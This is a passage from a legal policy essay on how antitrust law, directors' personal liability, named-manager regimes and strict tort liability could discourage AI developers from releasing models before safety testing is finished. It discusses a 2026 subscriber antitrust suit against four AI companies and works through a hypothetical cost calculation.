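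Developers have a better argument if the delay is a necessary part of a real joint project. Antitrust lawyers call such a delay an ancillary restraint. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophic risks and that such agreements increase output. Two companies that ran a joint test and held their models back until it was complete could make this argument more easily than two that only agreed on a later release date.

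A safety agreement can also break the law if it stops companies from doing more than a set minimum. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. AI developers that adopted a common testing standard would need to leave each company free to exceed it.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal to slow development, and that they made it mostly on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its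 own to slow down.

The public statements alone look like weak evidence of a deal, because endorsing an essay does not commit a company to delay any particular model. Amodei had also asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which suggests he thought the companies still needed permission. Private messages about launch dates would be much more damaging. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a small loss per subscriber could add up to large damages.

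The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

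AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep out new ones. Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement is a useful template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates.

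On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether developers needed clearer guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme, not cooperation between rivals. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI systems may do without approval. A board that neglected these would give prosecutors a reason to treat the company more harshly after an accident.

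The hypothetical developer's directors can lawfully decide to wait and publish their reasons, hoping the rival will follow. They should not let the chief executive call the rival to propose that both companies wait eight weeks. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. A letter would not stop subscribers from suing, and it often takes months, although in 2020 the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days.

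Competitors may also lobby together for a law requiring all of them to finish their tests, which would remove the need for an agreement. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that it does not need to wait for them or for an antitrust exemption before acting (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

### Making directors liable for systemic harm

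Legislators could instead increase directors' personal liability. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), by John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, argues for this at banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. Armour and Gordon argue that lawsuits cannot make such a bank pay for a financial crisis. They add that most of its stockholders also own shares in many other companies, which a crisis would harm, so raising the bank's share price by increasing systemic risk is bad even for them. They would make directors and officers more liable for mismanaging systemic risk, reducing the protection they now have from the business judgment rule and exculpation.

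The argument applies to AI fairly well. In the invented case, $180 billion of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the developer's stockholders also own the companies that suffer half of that harm. Releasing early then adds 2% × $110 billion, or $2.2 billion, to the stockholders' expected losses, which is more than the $2 billion early release earns. They would prefer to wait, particularly if they also own stock in the rival.

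Delaware directors may not currently run a company to protect its investors' wider portfolios. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder argued that Meta's directors should do so. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to investors as stockholders of that company.

The best objection to Armour and Gordon's proposal is that it would make directors too cautious. A director receives little of the profit from a useful model but could lose her house over a harmful one, so she may block releases that would benefit nearly everyone. After a disaster, judges would also have to decide whether she should have understood a risk that experts had disputed.

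A legislature could answer much of this by limiting the liability to catastrophic risks and capping it at a few years' pay. Germany already has a similar rule. If a stock corporation insures its executives, each must personally bear at least 10% of any loss, up to at least one and a half times annual fixed pay. But executives can buy their own insurance for that share, which weakens the rule. Capped liability would change behaviour only if directors could not insure against it.

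### Naming a responsible manager

The UK gives bank managers personal duties that regulators enforce. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank must state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve most of these managers before they start. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not have to show that she acted in bad faith, or wait for a stockholder to sue.

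One case closely resembles a rushed release. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. At an AI developer, a similar rule could make one named executive answer for whether the company had finished its safety tests, which would give that executive a personal reason to tell the board if it had not.

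Such a regime might drive away good candidates, who can earn as much in jobs with less personal risk. This may be a particular problem for AI companies, because few people understand both the technology and how to run a large company. The reply is that a manager needs to show only that she took reasonable steps, and that clear responsibilities protect her from blame for other people's failures. British banks have continued to fill these posts. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor.

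The regime also needs a regulator with enough expert staff to judge what was reasonable. No American agency yet has that role for frontier models.

### Making the company pay for more of the harm

The most direct way to change the company's decision is to make it pay for more than $20 billion of the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable for some harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. In the invented case, if the company had to pay for all $200 billion of harm, releasing early would add $4 billion to its expected losses, and its stockholders would want it to wait.

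The possibility that companies might relocate is a serious objection to stricter duties for directors in Delaware, since a company can reincorporate in Texas or Nevada and come under that state's rules. The objection is weaker against liability for accidents, because courts can apply the law of the place where the harm occurred, wherever the company is incorporated. A developer could avoid that law only by giving up its customers there, and even then its model might still cause harm there. Few developers would abandon the American market to avoid a federal liability law.

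A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the hypothetical developer could raise only $80 billion before going bankrupt, releasing early would add at most $1.6 billion to its expected losses, and its stockholders would still gain. Weil proposes requiring insurance and allowing larger damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, while the company can still pay. But insurers may refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate, and a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first.

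The American nuclear industry deals with part of this problem through a shared fund. If an accident at one reactor costs more than the reactor's insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to a fixed limit. A similar fund for AI would still cap what developers pay, but each would have a financial reason to care whether its rivals had finished their tests.
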